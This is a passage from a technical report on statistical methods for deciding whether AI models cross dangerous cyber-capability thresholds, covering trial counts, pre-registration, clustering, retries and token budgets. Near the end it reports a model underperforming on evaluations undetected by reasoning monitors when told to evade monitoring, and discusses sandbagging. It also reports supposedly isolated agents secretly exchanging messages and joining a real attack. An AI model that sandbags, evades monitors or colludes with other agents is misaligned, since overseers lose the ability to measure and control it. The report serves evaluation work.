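| Safeguards apply after | True rate 1% | True rate 5% | True rate 10% | True rate 20% |
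|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any success in 10 trials | 10% | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 3 or more successes in 10 trials | Under 1% | 1% | 7% | 32% |
| 6 or more successes in 50 trials | Under 1% | 4% | 38% | 95% |
| Any success in 59 trials | 45% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3 or more successes in 124 trials | 13% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If a model reaches the threshold only when the one-sided lower limit on its success rate exceeds 5%, it needs at least three successes in ten trials. GPT-5.5 would have missed the threshold with its original 2 in 10 and reached it with the later 3 in 10. With ten trials, this is a poor safety rule because it misses two-thirds of models with a true success rate of 20%. With 50 trials, it rarely misses those models but still misses most models with a true rate of 10%.

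The last two rules require safeguards unless the trials show that the success rate is below 5%, so models above that cut-off rarely go without them. However, the 59-trial rule also requires safeguards for 45% of models with a true rate of only 1%. Running 124 trials and allowing two successes reduces those false alarms to 13%.

Computing costs are modest for a large developer. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, 59 trials would cost about $10,000, 124 about $21,000 and 299 about $50,000. Failed runs could cost more, because a model that never reaches the objective may use its whole budget. Time may be the tighter limit. Fifty-nine runs of 15.4 hours each would take 38 days one after another, though testers could run several copies of the range at once.

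### Who has to prove what

The rules in the table differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Under the 50-trial rule, a model counts as below the threshold until it is shown to be above, while under the 59-trial and 124-trial rules it counts as above until it is shown to be below. Policies often omit this choice, even though it can matter more than the cut-off.

With a 5% cut-off and ten trials, zero, one or two successes can't show that a model's success rate is above 5%, and no result can show that it is below. If safeguards apply only once a model is shown to be dangerous, two or fewer successes won't trigger them. If safeguards apply until the model is shown to be safe, they will apply whatever the test result.

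*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether AI agents still work after a change, allows a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive". In its example, an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the lower limit of the interval is 78.9%, so the result isn't a pass. A cyber grade could use the same three verdicts, as long as the policy specifies which safeguards apply while the result is inconclusive.

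In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability, so it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It had only expert assessments and preliminary results from a few days of testing. Under a policy that required proof of Critical ability, the same evidence might have justified only further testing.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes precedents in biology. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a "compelling argument" that a model does not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. Neither company attached a confidence level, so an outsider can tell which conclusion bears the burden of proof but not how much evidence would meet it.

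The main argument for making developers show that a model is safe is that it gives them a reason to pay for enough trials. If somebody has to show that the model is dangerous instead, the developer benefits from running few trials, because small samples rarely prove anything. The objection is that many harmless models would face restrictions, or at least an expensive test. A cheap screening test could address much of this objection, because a model that can't complete simple tasks doesn't need 59 attempts at a hard range.

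The right balance depends on how much harm a missed dangerous model does compared with an unnecessary restriction. If it does ten times as much, a decision-maker who wants to minimise expected harm should apply safeguards unless the probability that the success rate exceeds the cut-off is below one in eleven. With a uniform prior and a 5% cut-off, that takes 46 failures in a row. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, 13 would be enough. The conventional 95% confidence level, which requires 59, is not based on either calculation.

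### Fixing the plan in advance

All these error rates assume that the testers chose the rule before they saw any results. Suppose a developer runs ten trials with each of three equally good harnesses and reports only the set with the fewest successes. A model with a 10% completion rate has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials in a given set, but a 72% chance of doing so in at least one of the three. Someone who saw only the reported set couldn't tell that the developer had selected it from three.

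Pre-registration means recording the plan, ideally with an outside party, before the first trial. For a cyber range, the plan should include the model version, harness, token budget, number of trials, definition of success, cut-off and confidence level. It should also cover how to count interrupted runs, such as GPT-6 Astra's twelfth on Zero Energy. Leaving that run out gives a lower limit of 72%, while counting it as a failure gives 62%. Both choices are defensible, but readers can trust either one much more if it was made before anyone knew the results.

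Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues set a similar condition for their stage-by-stage method. If testers choose the stages, the number of trials or the acceptance rule after seeing results, the original guarantee no longer holds and the combined procedure needs its own calculation. Kaur draws a parallel with medicine, where early drug approvals relied on the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to require pre-registered trials large enough to detect the effects in question.

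Testers who pre-register can still try as many prompts and harnesses as they like to find the model's best performance, then commit to the best set-up and run fresh trials with it. A success during exploration proves that the model can do the task, but it can't be pooled with the fresh trials to estimate how often the model succeeds.

### Stopping early

Stopping as soon as the results look convincing avoids unnecessary trials, but it amounts to choosing the stopping rule after seeing the results. Suppose a model's true rate is exactly 5%, and testers declare it higher when the one-sided lower limit exceeds 5%. They would be wrong about 2% of the time if they checked once, after 30 trials, but about 9% of the time if they checked after every trial and stopped the first time the limit exceeded 5%.

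Under the rule that any success in 59 trials triggers safeguards, testers can stop at the first success because later trials can't change the decision. A model with a 20% completion rate would need five trials on average, and one with a 60% rate fewer than two. Only models that rarely or never succeed would need close to the full 59. However, stopping at the first success gives a poor estimate of the completion rate.

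Sequential tests account for repeated checking. The classic version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible success rates by updating a likelihood ratio after each trial. In a test that distinguishes a 5% rate from a 20% rate with about a 5% chance of error either way, each success multiplies the ratio by 4 and each failure multiplies it by 0.84. Testers conclude that the rate is high if the ratio reaches 19 and low if it falls to 1/19. Eighteen failures in a row are enough to conclude that the rate is low, and three successes within the first ten trials are enough to conclude that it is high. With two or fewer successes in ten trials, testing would continue.

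This test needs about 19 trials on average if the true success rate is 20% and about 28 if it is 5%, compared with 50 for a similarly accurate test with a fixed number of trials. If the true rate is between 5% and 20%, the test can take longer and either verdict is possible. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which differences in success rate they don't mind missing.

In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) describe a way to convert a fixed-size test into one that can stop at any time. After each observation, their procedure calculates the probability that the original test would give a positive result at its full planned size, assuming no real effect in the remaining observations. Testing can stop once that probability is high enough. This could suit evaluators who have a fixed plan and don't want to design a new test.

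*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, AISI's own tool for early stopping. It ends testing when the credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. In nine validation experiments of about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, while changing the scores by only 0.006 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times its actual width, so that testing doesn't stop before a rare success has had a chance to appear.

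Those savings come from large suites of short questions, and they won't carry over to a cyber range with ten trials. If testers applied the same width rule to a single task, with a uniform prior and the tool's default 97% interval, and every trial failed, they would have to run 81 trials before they could stop, or more than 400 with the extra caution for low rates. A threshold decision also doesn't require a narrow interval. If the interval runs from 30% to 80% and the cut-off is 5%, the whole interval is already above the cut-off, and a test aimed at the cut-off would have stopped long before.

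Early stopping also makes results harder to compare. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point depends on the observed results, so two evaluations of the same model can end after different numbers of trials. A result of "3 of 9" also means something different when the test stops at the third success than when nine trials were planned, because the last trial is then always a success. Testers who stop early should publish the stopping rule with the count and calculate the interval with a method that accounts for that rule.

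## Retries, budgets and generalising across targets

UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model completed 56% of attacks on RangeBench, a large set of simulated networks, when testers named the vulnerable services and their known flaws, but 15% when they gave it only an entry address and an objective.

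If a model succeeds in one of ten attempts, the exact confidence interval for its success rate is 0.3% to 45%, but this interval applies only to The Last Ones, the cyber range used for the test. Policymakers also need to know about other targets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, for instance, uses The Last Ones as a proxy for AI ability in its model of cyber harm, but acknowledges that the cyber range doesn't directly measure how often real attacks would succeed.

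### Variation between runs and between targets

Suppose a model can always break into half of all company networks and never into the other half. Its overall success rate is 50%, but ten trials on one network will give either ten successes or none. After ten successes, the exact 95% interval is 69% to 100%, which includes the model's success rate on that network (100%) but not its rate across all networks (50%). More trials on the same network would only narrow the interval towards 100%.

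*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* separates the two sources of uncertainty. If testers choose M targets at random and run the model N times on each, the variance of the average success rate is

Var = v/M + q/(M × N)

Here v measures how much the true success rate p differs between targets, and q, the average of p(1 − p) over the targets, measures how much results differ between runs on the same target. More runs per target reduce only the term containing q, while more targets reduce both terms.

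The table shows how much this matters for a tester limited to 100 runs. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average, is as shown. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

| How the tester spends 100 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 runs on one target | 29 percentage points |
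| 10 runs on each of 10 targets | 10 percentage points |
| 1 run on each of 100 targets | 5 percentage points |

Even a million runs on the single target would leave the standard error at 29 points.

Two targets are not much better than one for estimating a model's average success rate across targets. AISI's results for the newer Claude Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, average 45%. If the two ranges are treated as a random sample, the standard formula for small samples gives a margin of error of 190 percentage points either way, so the results are compatible with any average. AISI also didn't pick its ranges at random, which no formula can correct for.

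### How many independent tasks RangeBench contains

Jiang and colleagues built RangeBench's 1,148 networks from 287 attack chains, each a fixed sequence of three vulnerable machines. They placed every chain in four networks that differ in the number and kind of surrounding machines, with about 7 visible machines in the smallest and about 50 in the largest. A model that can't exploit the second vulnerability in a chain will probably fail in all four networks, so those failures are not independent evidence.

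Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the social scientists' correction for this problem to language-model testing. With n results in groups, or clusters, the clustered standard error is

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on task i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum covers every pair of tasks in the same cluster. A pair adds to the uncertainty if both scores are above average or both are below it.

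When every cluster has m tasks and the average correlation between two tasks in a cluster is ρ, the formula simplifies to

SE_clustered = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect. Dividing the number of results by it gives the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information. On RangeBench, m is 4, so if ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5 and the 1,148 networks carry as much information as about 459 independent ones.

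| Assumed ρ | Equivalent independent networks | 95% margin on Kimi K3's 55.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,148 | ±2.9 points |
| 0.3 | 604 | ±4.0 points |
| 0.5 | 459 | ±4.5 points |
| 0.8 | 338 | ±5.3 points |
| 1 | 287 | ±5.7 points |

The 0.5 is an assumption, but anyone with the individual results could calculate the real value. Miller's figures for other tests suggest what is plausible. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one, which implies a ρ near 0.5. The four versions of a RangeBench chain have the same vulnerabilities in the same order, so their correlation could easily be higher.

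Even 287 probably overstates the number of independent tests, because the chains contain 861 vulnerable machines but only 213 different vulnerability environments. Each environment appears in about four chains on average, and two chains that share a hard vulnerability will tend to fail together. Jiang and colleagues also built all the networks from five basic layouts, and kept only those that a model with a guide had already attacked successfully. The results generalise to networks produced in the same way, but the standard error doesn't account for uncertainty about whether they generalise to a hospital or a bank.

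Clustering can change which differences between models appear statistically significant. GLM-5.2 completed 41.2% of the attacks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 36.2%. If all 1,148 results were independent, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01), but with ρ at 0.5 it would be much less surprising (p = 0.12).

Miller recommends comparing the models task by task, which recovers some of the lost precision because both attacked the same networks and some networks are harder for both. If the correlation between the two models' results were 0.5, this comparison would give p = 0.03.

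### One run on many networks, or many runs on one

Jiang and colleagues' main evaluation gave each model one run per network at each level of information, while AISI repeats one range about ten times. The two designs measure different things, so neither can replace the other.

AISI's design can estimate how reliably a model completes a particular attack, but not how much that rate would change on another network. RangeBench can estimate the average success rate across many networks of a certain kind, but with only one run on each, it can't show whether Kimi K3 succeeds about half the time on every network or nearly always on half of them. The four versions of each chain help a little, since a model that succeeds on two and fails on two is clearly inconsistent, but the surrounding machines could cause that inconsistency rather than chance. Kimi K3's success rate fell from 60.8% on the smallest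 networks to 50.2% on the largest.

A second run per network would largely solve this. Two runs on the same network would have different outcomes 49% of the time if Kimi K3 had the same 55.7% chance of success everywhere, and never if the network alone determined the outcome. The data for this comparison exist, because Jiang and colleagues ran Kimi K3 twice on each network with the fullest information to collect records of attacks for future training.

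After the second run, the benefit of further runs falls quickly if testers only want the overall average. In Miller's example, with evenly spread difficulty, two runs per task cut the variance by a third compared with one run, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. A sensible plan for cyber ranges might therefore be two or three runs on as many different networks as the testers can build, plus a longer series on one or two of them. Building a range as elaborate as Zero Energy takes more work than running the tests, but RangeFactory needed only about 16 minutes to set up and first test each of its much simpler networks.

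### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates the success rate on each target and the spread of rates across targets at the same time. A simple version for cyber ranges could be

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall average + model effect + target effect

The model treats target effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates its width. Partial pooling then moves each target's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the target has fewer trials. Suppose earlier results suggest that success rates across ranges follow a Beta(2, 3) distribution, with an average of 40%. After five failures in five trials on a new range, the estimate is 20% rather than zero. After 50 failures in 50 trials, it is under 4%, because the range's own results now outweigh the earlier ones.

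In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) describe software that AISI built to fit such models, including to tests with fewer than 20 results. They point out that few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous just because the cut-off is 25% correct. A Bayesian model instead gives the probability that the true rate exceeds the cut-off, as in the single-range calculations earlier.

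Statisticians at NIST, the US standards agency, have since given similar advice. Their *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. The report also shows that equal averages can hide different patterns of variation. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but results varied more between questions on one task and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the other.

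The 2026 conference paper *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with simpler methods. Methods that ignored how the data were grouped gave biased estimates and could produce false differences between AI models. Redrawing whole clusters at random, a common alternative, accounted for the grouping, but its estimates varied a lot with the amount of data. In a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimate of the effect of extra reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

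When a hierarchical model is fitted to only two ranges, its estimate of how much results vary between targets depends mostly on what the analyst assumed beforehand. Testers who use such a model for a threshold decision should publish that assumption and show how the answer changes under a different one.

### Intervals in the Kimi K3 assessment

UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, published a week after Moonshot released the model, shows how testers can report limited evidence. They combined results from several benchmarks into one index of cyber ability, on which a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a task, and gave each model's score a 95% interval. Kimi K3's interval was wider than the others because the way it was hosted restricted the tests they could run. Its score came only from ExploitBench, while the other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas.

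Kimi K3 didn't achieve full code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. If the tasks are treated as independent trials, the upper limit on Kimi K3's success rate is about 9%. But all 41 tasks involve flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, so they form one large cluster as evidence about software in general. Even a ρ of 0.2 would make them equivalent to fewer than five independent tasks.

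UK AISI and CAISI reported how many times Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones, along with the number of attempts and the 100-million-token limit, so readers can calculate a confidence interval. They concluded that Kimi K3 performs significantly below the leading models, two of which had finished the range in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The completions alone are moderate evidence for this (p = 0.06 and p = 0.02), and the step counts also support it, with an average of 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the most capable US models.

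Model rankings may carry over to new targets better than success rates do. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench (32% to 24%), The Last Ones (17 steps to 11) and RangeBench (56% to 41%). One pair of models is weak evidence, but a threshold defined relative to a known model might be easier to apply across ranges than one defined by a percentage.

### Retries

An attacker who fails once may be able to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 20% per attempt, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. The chance that all k attempts succeed, usually written pass^k, is p^k.

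These formulas hold for one target with a fixed p, but they can be badly wrong when applied to an average over many targets. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt on average. The retry formula predicts that it would solve 88% of tasks within five attempts, but the real figure was 52.9%. The formula also predicts five successes in five attempts on 0.5% of tasks, but the real figure was 15.5%. As in METR's time-horizon data, repeated attempts at one task mostly gave the same result.

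The next table shows the effect for three imaginary models that all succeed 20% of the time on average.

| Success rates across targets | At least one success in 10 tries at one target | At least one success in 1 try at each of 10 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on every target | 89% | 89% |
| 40% on half, zero on the rest | 50% | 89% |
| 100% on a fifth, zero on the rest | 20% | 89% |

The middle column applies to a spy who needs one particular company's secrets. The last column applies to a criminal who will take money from anyone, for whom only the average success rate matters. The same benchmark score can therefore mean very different risks to a chosen victim, and testers can distinguish those risks only by repeating runs on each target.

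The correct way to estimate pass@k is to calculate it for each target and then average the results. With c successes in n trials on a target, the unbiased estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), which is the share of groups of k trials that contain at least one success. The estimated chance that all k trials succeed is C(c, k)/C(n, k). Kimi K3's one success in ten trials gives a pass@5 of 50%. Its pass@10 would be 100%, as it would for any model with at least one success in ten trials, so k should be well below n.

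Retries also magnify uncertainty. The interval for Kimi K3's success rate on The Last Ones is 0.3% to 45%, which implies a 2.5% to 99.7% chance of at least one success in ten new attempts.

Whether an attacker gets those attempts depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environments that an attacker can reset from those that retain the effects of earlier attempts. An attacker who analyses a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, so pass@k is the right measure. If a login system locks an account after several failures, the attacker has to prepare elsewhere and rely on the first real attempt, so the single-attempt rate fits better. If the attacker needs several successes and one failure would expose the whole campaign, the right measure is the chance that all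 k attempts succeed.

Most real cases probably lie in between. If defenders catch and exclude the attacker after each failure with probability d, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, the chance of eventual success is

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p at 20%, this gives 71% if defenders catch one failure in ten, 33% if they catch half, and 20% if they catch every one. In this example, better detection would protect a company substantially without changing the model's success rate per attempt.

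### Cost per success

A low success rate is less reassuring when failed attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of one success is c/p. Using GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run on Zero Energy as c, a model with a 20% success rate would cost $840 per success, and one with a 1% rate would cost $16,800. For an attack that could bring in millions, even $16,800 is not much of an obstacle.

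Successful and failed runs rarely cost the same, so it is better to count them separately:

Cost per success = cost of a successful run + cost of a failed run × (1 − p)/p

If a successful run costs $50, a failed run uses its whole budget of $230, and 20% of runs succeed, each success costs $970 on average, of which $920 pays for failed runs. An attacker who learned to abandon hopeless runs early could cut the cost sharply without a better model.

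Jiang and colleagues report median times and tool calls rather than prices, which still allows a rough comparison of effort. The last two columns show these medians divided by the success rate, to estimate the effort per success. A proper calculation would use means instead of medians, and the results apply to an attacker who moves on to a new network after each attempt.

| Model | Success rate | Minutes per attempt | Minutes per success | Tool calls per success |
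|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55.7% | 44.6 | 80 | 248 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.2% | 46.8 | 114 | 352 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 48.5 | 134 | 420 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 23.5% | 27.4 | 117 | 366 |

GPT-5.6-Luna has by far the lowest success rate, but it ends failed attempts sooner, so it needs about as much time per success as GLM-5.2 and less than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A ranking by success rate alone would not show this. But GPT-5.6-Luna would fail more than three times for every success, and an attacker who has to avoid attention would care more about those failures than about time.

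### Token budgets

An attacker can also use more tokens on each attempt. In AISI's original study of The Last Ones, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) found that progress grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau. A model that averaged 10 steps at 10 million tokens and 16 at 100 million would average about 22 at a billion if the trend continued.

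Later results from AISI are less uniform. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined five models on The Last Ones and counted performance as flat if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Three models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 was stuck early in the attack and Mythos Preview was already completing most of it. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

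A threshold such as "completes the range in 20% of trials" is therefore undefined unless it specifies a budget. If a model's completion rate is 5% at 10 million tokens and 25% at 100 million, two testers can both measure correctly and still disagree about whether it crosses the threshold. McFadyen and colleagues also found that much of newer models' advantage appears at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. A small fixed budget can hide the progress that a threshold should detect.

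A fixed budget makes results comparable, but real attackers can spend more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, a test capped at 100 million tokens measures what an attacker can do for about $230. A criminal group could spend ten times that on one victim, and a government thousands of times that. Prices also differ between models and fall over time, so the same token cap corresponds to different amounts of money across models and years.

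A larger token budget allows either one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, counting a set of short runs as a success if any of them succeeded. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, splitting 10 million tokens into ten runs raised the average success rate from 66% to 72%. With less than about 5 million tokens in total, one long run was better, because the short ones ended before making much progress. The newest models gained least from splitting. The study didn't test cyber ranges, but long runs would probably also work better for a 32-step attack.

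For a threshold decision, the developer could choose the attacker it is worried about, convert that attacker's resources into a budget, and report the completion rate at that budget and at a tenth of it. If the rate is still rising between the two, the rate at the full budget is a lower bound on what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve. The developer can calculate another lower bound from retries without further testing. If a model has a 20% chance of completing a resettable range with 100 million tokens, an attacker with a billion tokens can make ten independent attempts and has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, even if longer runs bring no improvement.

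## Measurement errors that more trials do not remove

OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on a new set of browser flaws at 5.5%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model's successor, reports a rate of 11.5% when Sol hit fewer of the test's built-in limits. Running more trials of the first test would only have made the 5.5% estimate more precise.

A systematic error pushes results in the same direction every time, so it doesn't average out, and confidence intervals take no account of it. Suppose a scoring program wrongly passes a fraction a of failed attempts and wrongly fails a fraction b of successful ones. If the true success rate is p, the expected measured rate is

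m = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The number of trials doesn't appear in the formula, and running more trials can make a false success more likely to be recorded. If a is 2%, a model that can never succeed still has a 70% chance of at least one recorded success in 59 trials, enough to trigger safeguards under the 59-trial rule described earlier. A tester who knows a and b can recover the true rate as (m − a)/(1 − a − b). Most systematic errors can't be corrected this way because nobody knows their size, but their direction is usually clear.

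| Error | Effect on the measured rate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak harness | Lowers it | Have a separate team try to raise the score |
| Too little time or too few tokens | Lowers it | Raise every limit and see whether the score rises |
| Refusals | Lowers it | Count refusals, and test a version trained not to refuse |
| Broken tasks | Lowers it, but may provoke cheating | Confirm that each task has a working solution |
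| Deliberate underperformance | Lowers it | Train a copy on similar tasks and retest |
| Solutions in training data | Raises it | Use tasks newer than the training data |
| Unintended shortcuts | Raises it | Read the transcripts of successful runs |
| Faulty scoring | Either | Score attempts whose correct result is known |
| Targets easier than described | Raises it | Repeat the attack on the ordinary released product |

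### How much more a model can do with better support

Most published measurements of elicitation vary the limits on a run, such as time or tokens, which are easy to change. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 25% on ExploitGym with two hours per task and 35% with six. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average.

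Larger token budgets also lengthen time horizons. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that AISI's estimate for the leading models as a group rose from about two hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The eight-hour threshold in METR's example framework lies between those figures, so whether a model crosses it could depend on the token budget.

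AISI now tests models at several token budgets and treats a result as meaningful only once extra tokens stop extending what the model can do. This is a good check, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores can also stop rising because of a cap on turns or a timeout, so testers need to raise all the limits together. A 300-turn cap held back GPT-5.6 Sol on the browser flaws, and a larger token budget would not have raised that cap.

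There is much less evidence about what skilled people can add. David Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using additional training and human expertise. He gave no before-and-after scores, so the size of the gain is unknown. But a released model stays in use for months, and an attacker could use that time to do the same.

### Safety margins

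A safety margin is the gap between the measured score at which safeguards start and the level of ability that would be dangerous. It is there in case attackers get more out of a model than the testers did. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

That change multiplies the odds of success by about eight. A developer may want safeguards for any model that a well-equipped attacker could get to succeed 20% of the time. If it expects such an attacker to improve the odds eightfold, it should apply the safeguards at a measured success rate of 3%. Adding a fixed margin, such as 25 percentage points, would work badly because it would assign a 25% success rate to a model that can't do the task at all.

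The margin has to be applied to the upper confidence limit, because multiplying an observed success rate of zero by eight still gives zero. Fifty-nine failures in a row put the upper limit at 5%, and an eightfold margin on the odds raises it to 30%. The test therefore rules out only success rates above 30% for the better-equipped attacker.

Developers should measure the margin separately for each model. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), British, European Union and Australian testers changed one setting at a time on two open models, and one of the models gained almost nothing from more tokens. Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a margin based on last year's model is probably too small.

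### Refusals and broken tasks

Testers can correct for refusals by leaving refused questions out of the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for a test of biology troubleshooting, which raises the model's score from 48% to 63%. If the adjustment only drops the refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of them all. The adjusted score is accurate only if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, but a model may refuse the most dangerous questions, which could also be the hardest.

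A better solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI did this for its most sensitive biology tests. It ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without production safeguards, but switching off the filters around a model doesn't remove the refusals it learned in training, so testers still need to count refusals.

Broken tasks are common. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on an 869-task version. If 30% to 40% of those tasks are impossible, the model solved between 61% and 71% of the possible ones.

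However, that estimate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own results. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the original 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. If at least 30% were impossible, at least 269 should have remained unsolved. Either the creators' estimate is too high, or models received credit for some tasks that they solved in an unintended way.

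### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected by monitors that read its written reasoning. This does not show that the model sandbagged in its cyber tests.

Sandbagging can't undermine a genuine success, so it matters mainly when a developer wants to conclude that a model is below a threshold. One warning sign is that a model fails easy tasks but solves harder ones requiring the same skill. This is weak evidence by itself, because testers may have misjudged the difficulty, as seems to have happened with Irregular's FrontierCyber.

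A stronger check is to train a copy of the model on similar tasks and reward it for success. If its score jumps after very little training, it probably had the ability already. A small gain is less informative, because the training may have failed to bring out an ability the model has.

### The perfect score on ExploitBench

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, whose tasks all use published flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Contamination, the presence of test solutions in a model's training data, may have inflated this score. In one run that OpenAI describes, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and succeeded with that instead. ExploitBench gives full credit for such a run.

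In response, OpenAI built a new test set of 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits.

Astra's results on the new set are good evidence that it can do more than repeat memorised solutions. Astra may still have relied on general methods learned from older exploits, but that counts as real ability because an attacker using the model would benefit from them too. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test. A strict scorer might reject those runs because these were not the assigned flaws, but finding zero-days is closer to what the Critical threshold describes than exploiting an assigned flaw is.

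Twenty flaws are too few for a precise estimate. OpenAI doesn't give the number of trials, but all three scores are multiples of 0.5%, which would fit 200 trials, or ten per flaw. If every flaw were equally hard, 200 trials would give Astra's score a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the model always succeeded on some flaws and never on others, the margin would be about 21 points, however many times OpenAI repeated the test.

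The set is large enough to suggest that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the strength of the evidence depends on the turn limit. In the all-or-nothing case, Astra's score corresponds to roughly 8 flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol's to roughly 1 (p = 0.02), or 2 with fewer limits (p = 0.06). If Astra also solved those 2, comparing the models flaw by flaw lowers the second p-value to 0.03.

The fall from 100% to 39% is not a reliable measure of contamination. ExploitBench gives full credit if any of five attempts achieves code execution, while the new scores appear to be averages over attempts. A model with a 39% chance of success on each attempt would score 92% under the five-attempt rule. The new flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI notes that some may not allow code execution under the test's conditions. If five of the 20 don't, Astra's score on the other 15 is 52%.

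To separate memory from difficulty, testers could compare a model's success rate on flaws disclosed shortly before its training cutoff with its rate on flaws disclosed shortly after. The two groups should be about equally hard, so a sudden drop after the cutoff would suggest that the model remembered the earlier flaws. The new set doesn't measure how well Astra would do against phones or company networks, and it will stop being new once developers train models on data from after August 2026.

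### When agents study the scoring

The Hugging Face break-in began with an ExploitGym run. Researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR (Wijk and Cotra) and Redwood Research (Greenblatt), studied it on site at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

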